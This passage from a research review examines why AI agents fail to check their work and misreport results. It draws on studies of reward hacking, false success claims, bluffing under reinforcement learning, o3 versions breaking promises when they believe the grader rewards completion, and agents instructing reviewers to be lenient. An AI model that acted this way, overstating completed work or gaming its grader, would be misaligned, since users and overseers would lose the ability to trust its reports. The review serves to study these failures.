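Writing tests before seeing the code also helped the verifier notice a gap in the specification. The researchers had deliberately left five points of the documents service's specification open, including whether an idempotency key may be empty. The two-phase verifier raised that question in all five runs, while the builder and the verifier that started from the code never did. Finished code already contains an answer, so a verifier that reads it first may not notice the question. A verifier that has to write down the expected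 result from the specification alone is more likely to notice it.

### From a request to a formal condition

Software could check an agent's result if another program could turn the user's request into a formal condition. Language models can write such conditions, but they often don't match what the user meant. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies of how to specify, verify and enforce safe behavior in agents. On one benchmark, only 24.8–34.2% of the models' translations into PDDL, a standard language for describing planning problems, had the right meaning.

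The translations usually follow the grammar of the formal language, so software accepts them without complaint. Take the original refund request, in which the customer asks for the card she paid with. A model might write the first of these conditions when the second is correct:

```
refunded(order, 80)
refunded(order, 80, card_4417)
```

Both are valid, but a program that proved the first would add a false assurance to a refund to the wrong card.

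The figure of 24.8–34.2% is a poor estimate of what current models can do with a refund. It comes from a single benchmark, and the review includes studies from as far back as 2022. Dantas and colleagues give seven of their nine main findings the lowest grade for certainty. A refund also needs only one short condition, while a planning problem needs a description of every object and action involved.

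Even when software checks a correct condition, the agent may not finish the task. In a study of agents on tau-bench that the review describes, software blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Like RUIBench's checks on grasps and placements, the software judged single actions, and blocking a bad one gave the agent no guidance on how to reach the goal.

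A person can catch a wrong translation only if they can read it. For the refund, the agent could restate the condition in ordinary language and ask the customer to confirm "$80 to the card ending in 4417" before it pays. A larger task might have too many conditions for anyone to read carefully. Sion and April leave this approval to a person, but their experiment gave the verifiers a finished specification, so it doesn't show how many mistakes that person would find.

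## Why agents skip or fail the check

An agent that refunds the wrong card may never have opened the ledger, or it may have opened it and overlooked the error. The studies suggest six explanations: no error message prompted a check, training rewarded apparent success, the check repeated the agent's misreading, the agent trusted its own account of what it had done, the agent couldn't tell success from failure, or nobody had recorded what the user wanted. Several can be true at once, but they lead to different predictions.

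### Nothing prompts a check

A silent fault gives an agent no reason to stop and check. Liu, Da and colleagues took this view of their phone agents and described the agents' robustness as a side effect of retrying. If they are right, agents should recover less often from silent faults than from other faults, and a reminder to check should help. Results from ToolMaze, the benchmark with simulated broken tools, support both predictions.

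But agents also ignore visible signs of failure. Robot agents declared success after receiving an image of a fallen domino, and coding agents dismissed most of their own failing tests. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) waited until small models had failed an arithmetic puzzle, then inserted a message saying that a verifier had found the answer incorrect. The message made the models' admissions of failure no more consistent than a paragraph break alone did. Supplying the first words of a report had a larger effect.

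The explanation also doesn't account for why agents don't habitually check their results. In a grid puzzle from the same study, checks were largely absent unless the training data included examples of checking. Whether an agent needs a prompt to check therefore depends partly on its training.

### Training rewards apparent success

Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an April 2026 essay by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, describes Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 skipping the harder parts of large tasks and then claiming to have finished. Greenblatt calls this "apparent-success-seeking" and mainly blames reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores a model's attempts and training makes the high-scoring behavior more likely. If the grader can't distinguish finished work from a convincing description of it, the model can get the same score with less work by producing the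 description.

This predicts that agents will tend to err by claiming success, especially where graders have trouble checking, and that they will often admit they fell short when asked. Greenblatt reports that a model asked whether it completed the full instructions typically says immediately that it didn't. The file reviews in OverclaimBench also fit the prediction, since a grader who reads only the final brief can't see which files the agent opened.

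### A false claim that earned full reward

In *EnvOpt*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a training task in which honesty did not affect the reward. In their experiments, one AI agent builds practice tasks for a smaller model and the verifiers, which are programs that score each attempt. In this task, the smaller model had to deliver some audio clips by an authorized route and report the delivery status accurately.

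In two recorded attempts, the model tried to send the clips to a "download tray" before it had permission, and the tool rejected the call. The model apologized for the error in one attempt, but in the other it told the user that it had "prepared and delivered the bundle". In both attempts it later obtained permission, delivered the clips to an approved shelf and earned full reward. The verifier checked the choice of clips, the approved delivery receipt and the absence of other deliveries, but not the conversation.

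This reward was indifferent to the false claim, which is different from favoring it. The training method, GRPO, compares attempts at the same task. In its simplest form, it calculates

advantage = reward − average reward of the group

and makes behavior with a positive advantage more likely. The recorded attempts at this task all earned full reward, so they all had an advantage of zero, and training favored neither reply. Suppose instead that two attempts in a group of eight had failed and earned 0. The average would be 0.75, and the truthful and false replies would each have an advantage of 0.25. Training would then reinforce both equally.

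The faulty verifier came from an ordinary coding agent that Huang and colleagues used for comparison. Their own method adds an independent reviewer. In a file-archiving task, the reviewer found that a verifier accepted an archive nobody had requested. The builder then changed the verifier to inspect the agent's actions as well as the final files.

### What an indifferent reward does to honesty

Feng and colleagues measured the effect of rewarding only correct answers during training. They first taught a 1.5-billion-parameter model to report its failures on puzzles that require an arithmetic expression equal to a target number. They then ran the same reinforcement learning procedure 20 times.

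The resulting models solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles, but the share of failures they reported ranged from 26% to 90%. The average share reported fell only slightly, from 68% before training to 63% afterward, and half the runs ended above the starting point. Tiny rounding differences in the computation were enough to change the outcome. Smaller experiments with the Gemma and Phi models did not show such a large spread.

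A wrong answer earned no reward in this experiment, whatever the model wrote about it. Greenblatt's explanation applies only if a false claim can earn a reward that an honest admission can't. *Reward Engine* (2026) gives the example of a weekly report that states a completion rate of 92% when the underlying data show 78%. The report passes a test that checks whether the file exists, and it can pass a model judge that grades the overall impression. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* mentions a real case where a model trained to simulate an agent's surroundings learned to insert assurances of success. These raised the judge's scores without making the simulation more accurate.

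Training for robustness can create a milder version of the same incentive. *Bench2Robust* (2026) trains agents to recover from faults. A completed task earns up to 1 and an incomplete one up to 0.3, depending on how many of the required actions the agent took. The reward includes nothing for correctly recognizing that a task is impossible.

### When bluffing pays

In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) worked out when such a reward teaches a model to bluff. In one task, a small model says whether a Python function is correct. The answer "correct" earns *b* without any check, because tests can't prove a program right. The answer "buggy" earns *r* only if the model supplies an input on which the function fails.

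If the function has a bug, "correct" is a bluff that always pays *b*. An honest attempt pays *r* with probability *p*, the model's success rate at finding such an input. Honesty pays better when

*p* × *r* / *b* > 1

One of the models had a *p* of 0.735. If a bluff and a successful honest attempt both earned a reward of 1, bluffing would earn 1 and an honest attempt would earn 0.735 on average. The reward for honest success therefore has to be at least 1.36 times the reward for a bluff. The researchers tested this threshold rule in seven set-ups covering code, logic and arithmetic. In six of them, runs far enough below the threshold ended with the model bluffing nearly all the time. No run above the threshold ended that way in any of the seven.

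Functions without bugs complicate the rule, because "correct" is the right answer for them and learning to give it there also encourages the bluff. The full condition is

*p̃* × *r* / *b* > 1 + *κ*

where *κ* measures this extra pull and *p̃* is the success rate weighted toward the functions on which the model still gives both answers. The pull weakens during training as the model settles on its answers for the correct functions. A run just above the threshold may therefore bluff more at first and then recover.

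The researchers also compared this reward with one given to honest attempts at random, with the same average reward at the start. On a logic task slightly below the threshold, all four models rewarded for valid evidence recovered and ended 68–85% honest, while all four rewarded at random ended up bluffing. The first group could increase its reward by getting better at producing evidence. So a model's skill affects what training teaches it, because a model that can seldom demonstrate a bug gets more reward by saying there is none.

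Bottman and Oblomkov deliberately rewarded unchecked answers. Their experiments show how such a reward affects small models, but not how often AI companies use one.

### Models that act on what they think the grader wants

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from a large commercial training run. The researchers, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a run that trained its capabilities without safety training. They changed what the model believed about its grader and measured whether its behavior changed.

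The researchers trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards completing the task at any cost and company leaders who want honesty. In the other copy's documents, the grader rewards honesty and the leaders want the task completed at any cost. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a file-editing tool, before attempting a coding task that was hard to finish without it. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

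| Version of o3 | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. The late version's 87% rate was close to its rate before it saw any of the documents, so the main change came from the model's belief that the grader rewards honesty. The gap also started small and grew large in a second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report.

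This supports the claim that reinforcement learning can make a model's honesty depend on what it expects a grader to reward. It is only indirect evidence about unchecked work, because the model knew it was breaking its promise, while the refund agent may have believed the refund was right. The versions tested also lacked the safety training that a released model receives.

### Rewarding honest reports

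If training causes the problem, rewarding honest reports should reduce it. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes rewarding the model for admitting failure on impossible tasks. The share of deceptive answers fell from 47% for o3 to 17% for the GPT-5 reasoning model on coding tasks with an obstacle the model couldn't remove, from 61% to 11% when browsing tools were broken, and from 87% to 9% on questions about a missing image.

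These differences are large, but the two models differ in many other ways, so we can't attribute the whole improvement to the reward. The tests also closely resemble the training tasks. In the study by Smyth and colleagues, the GPT-5.6 models gave misleading reviews, which suggests that the improvement doesn't fully carry over to other work.

In their coding experiments, Feng and colleagues found that rewarding admissions of failure can increase or restore them, but only while the model still makes some to reward. As an alternative, they penalized the model for drifting from its original behavior on failed attempts. In a model with 7 billion parameters, this reduced the share of failures that the model falsely claimed as successes from 27% to 14%, and the share it ended without comment from 21% to 2%. With the smaller model, the penalty also lowered the share of puzzles solved.

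Rewarding honesty can also make reports less accurate or complete. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* notes that penalizing only false claims encourages agents to leave things out. It proposes comparing three reports on the same work, one overstated, one accurate and one so hedged that it is useless. Bottman and Oblomkov found that too large a reward for honest bug reports creates false alarms. At three times the break-even reward, both of their code models called about half of the correct programs buggy.

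None of these experiments measured whether an agent rewarded for honest reports also checks its work more often. It might only get better at reporting failures it has already detected.

### What the training explanation leaves open

Training alone can't explain why GPT-6 Astra claimed success in a far larger share of its failed runs in RUIBench than in CodeActionBench. The idea that training teaches different habits for different situations would fit any rate, so it predicts very little.

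Smyth and colleagues also suggest a version of this explanation that doesn't require a faulty grader. If the training tasks were easy enough that models always did the work they reported, a model that learned to do the work would have earned the same rewards as one that learned to say it had done the work. The two would behave differently only later, on longer or more tedious tasks. A developer could distinguish between the two explanations by searching its training records for false claims that earned a reward. Outside researchers usually can't see those records.

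### The check repeats the misreading

In its analysis of hard command-line tasks, Turing attributes many failures to agents misreading the task and carrying the same misreading into both the solution and the check. If this is right, the agent does check its work, but the check passes despite the error, and running it again won't reveal the problem. Someone who reads the task afresh should find more of these errors, although different programmers sometimes made the same mistake in the 27 separately written programs that Knight and Leveson studied.

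Kimi K3's tests of its metal simulation fit this exactly, but incomplete tests were far more common in that study than shared errors. An agent that opens one of 240 files and reports reading them all hasn't misread anything either. In the robot experiment, the fresh judge read the same instruction as the agent and recognized most of the failures, so the instruction probably wasn't the problem.

### The agent trusts its own account

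An agent that works on a task for an hour also writes notes along the way about how well it is going. Greenblatt finds that these accounts mislead other models too. A separate model asked to review the work sometimes accepts a write-up that claims something the agent never achieved, occasionally even when told to look for that exact kind of cheating. Agents that start their own reviewers sometimes give them instructions that make the reviews more lenient.

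If the agent's account of its own work is the problem, a reader who never sees that account should do better than the agent. The fresh judge of the robot images did do better, and models wrote better tests when they couldn't see their own faulty code. We can't credit the missing account alone for either result, because the robot judge also had to answer a direct question, and the test writers couldn't see the code either.

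Advani's results point the other way, since hiding everything the service agent said did little to help the judges.

### Why the image judge did better than the transcript judges

Advani's transcript judges did little better than guessing, while the image judge recognized most false claims and rejected few true ones. The different metrics don't explain the gap, because AUROC equals balanced accuracy for a yes-or-no verdict, so the image judge's 0.83 and 0.90 are directly comparable with the transcript judges' 0.65 or less. The selection of robot tasks also helped the image judge by an unknown amount.

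Advani's judges were also mostly much older models than GPT-6 Astra, and they had worse evidence. An image shows where the dominoes are, but a transcript may show only that a refund tool returned "success". *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) describes a similar difficulty in a test where agents reconcile orders. An honest but unsuccessful agent overstated its accuracy, while an agent that raised its score by excluding some orders filed a literally true report. A monitor that reads only the reports is unlikely to be able to tell which agent cheated.

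To separate these causes, researchers could give GPT-4o and GPT-6 Astra the same service conversations in several forms:

- the whole transcript;
- the customer's request and the final changes to the database;
- the request, the changes and the agent's closing message.

If GPT-4o did well when given the database changes, poor evidence was the main obstacle. If GPT-6 Astra did well with the transcript alone, the older judges probably lacked the ability. If adding the agent's closing message made either model worse, the message was misleading it. For these comparisons to be fair, every judge would have to answer the same question, and the researchers would have to use the same metric throughout.

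### The agent can't tell success from failure

Egashira and colleagues state this explanation most strongly, concluding that agents can build software they can't verify. If this explanation is right, a fresh judge with the same evidence will also fail, and better models or better sensors will help. Robot assembly fits well, since none of the 13 judges in FailBench could reliably tell from images whether precisely fitted parts were in place. The small Qwen model whose tests made its repairs worse also fits.

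In other cases, the agent evidently had the information. *DecepEval* (2026) describes a coding agent that was under pressure to deliver and whose instructions said it would be penalized immediately if it honestly reported leaving code unmodified. The agent understood the defect but overstated how much it had finished. Most agents in this report faced no such threat, so the case shows only that an agent can understand a failure and misreport it.

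Bottman and Oblomkov studied a model that had learned to bluff on logic problems. Before the bluffing began, they fitted a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations. The probe could still identify the true answer once the model was bluffing, so the information was still in the model even though its answers didn't reflect it. An agent that never opens the ledger, by contrast, has no information in its activations about which card received the money.

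### Nobody recorded what the user wanted

If nobody recorded what the user needs, as with the customer's closed account, an agent can't find the error by checking its work against the records. If this explanation is right, asking the user will help and rechecking the work won't.

Questions helped agents considerably in the freelance software tasks, though agents still did worse than when they received every requirement in writing. But in most of the failures in this report, the agent had access to the condition it broke. The original refund request identified the card, and the reviewers had the list of files.

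The studies probably understate how often missing information is the cause. A benchmark can count a failure only if someone wrote down the condition that the agent broke. Real users often leave things out of their requests, but wishes that nobody recorded seldom appear in the data.

### Whether the gap shrinks as models improve

Better agents fail less often, so their users receive fewer false reports. It is less clear whether agents become more honest about the failures that remain. Among OpenAI's models, deception rates fell from o3 to GPT-5, and newer Claude models summarize visible failures more honestly than older ones. But in OverclaimBench, more capable models in the Claude and GPT families were no less likely to mislead the user when they had left files unread. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, both newer still, claimed success in most of their failed runs in RUIBench.

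In April 2026, Greenblatt gave a 70% chance that the problem would be greatly reduced within a year and a 45% chance that it would almost disappear. Both forecasts were for tasks as hard for future models as Greenblatt's tasks were for the models of the time. Greenblatt expected the problem to persist on tasks where experts disagree and no program can check the answer. The later results show that false reports are still common in long file reviews and robot work, but the forecasts don't quite cover those tasks.

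Two of the training experiments are reasons not to assume steady progress. The o3 versions became more sensitive to their grader as training continued, so more reinforcement learning could make the problem worse unless the graders improve. The same procedure can also produce one model that admits 26% of its failures and another that admits 90%, so a single honest model doesn't show that models are becoming more honest.

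### The cases compared

| Case | Kind of fault | Evidence available | Who checked | What was missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of an acquisition | Figure deleted from the agent's plan | Slide deck containing the figure | Nobody | The buyer's multiple |
| Broken tools in ToolMaze | Implausible result without an error | The result itself | The agent, more often after a warning | Negative prices, impossible totals |
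| Quiet hotel room | Request never saved | The booking record | Nobody | An empty field |
| File reviews by Smyth and colleagues | Files left unread | The agent's own tool calls | Nobody before the report | Unread files and the defects in them |
| Kimi K3's metal simulation | Misread parameter | The task's specification | The agent, with its own tests | The misreading |
| Data table for Angular | Library code unused or missing | The source code | The supplied browser tests | Parts the demo never called |
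| Robot dominoes | Fallen domino | The final camera images | A fresh model, afterward | By the agent, the gap in the chain |
| Audio delivery in Huang and colleagues | Rejected delivery reported as done | The tool's rejection | A verifier of the final state | The false claim |
| Football query without a date | Detail missing from the request | Only the user's knowledge | Nobody, unless the agent asked | The intended game |
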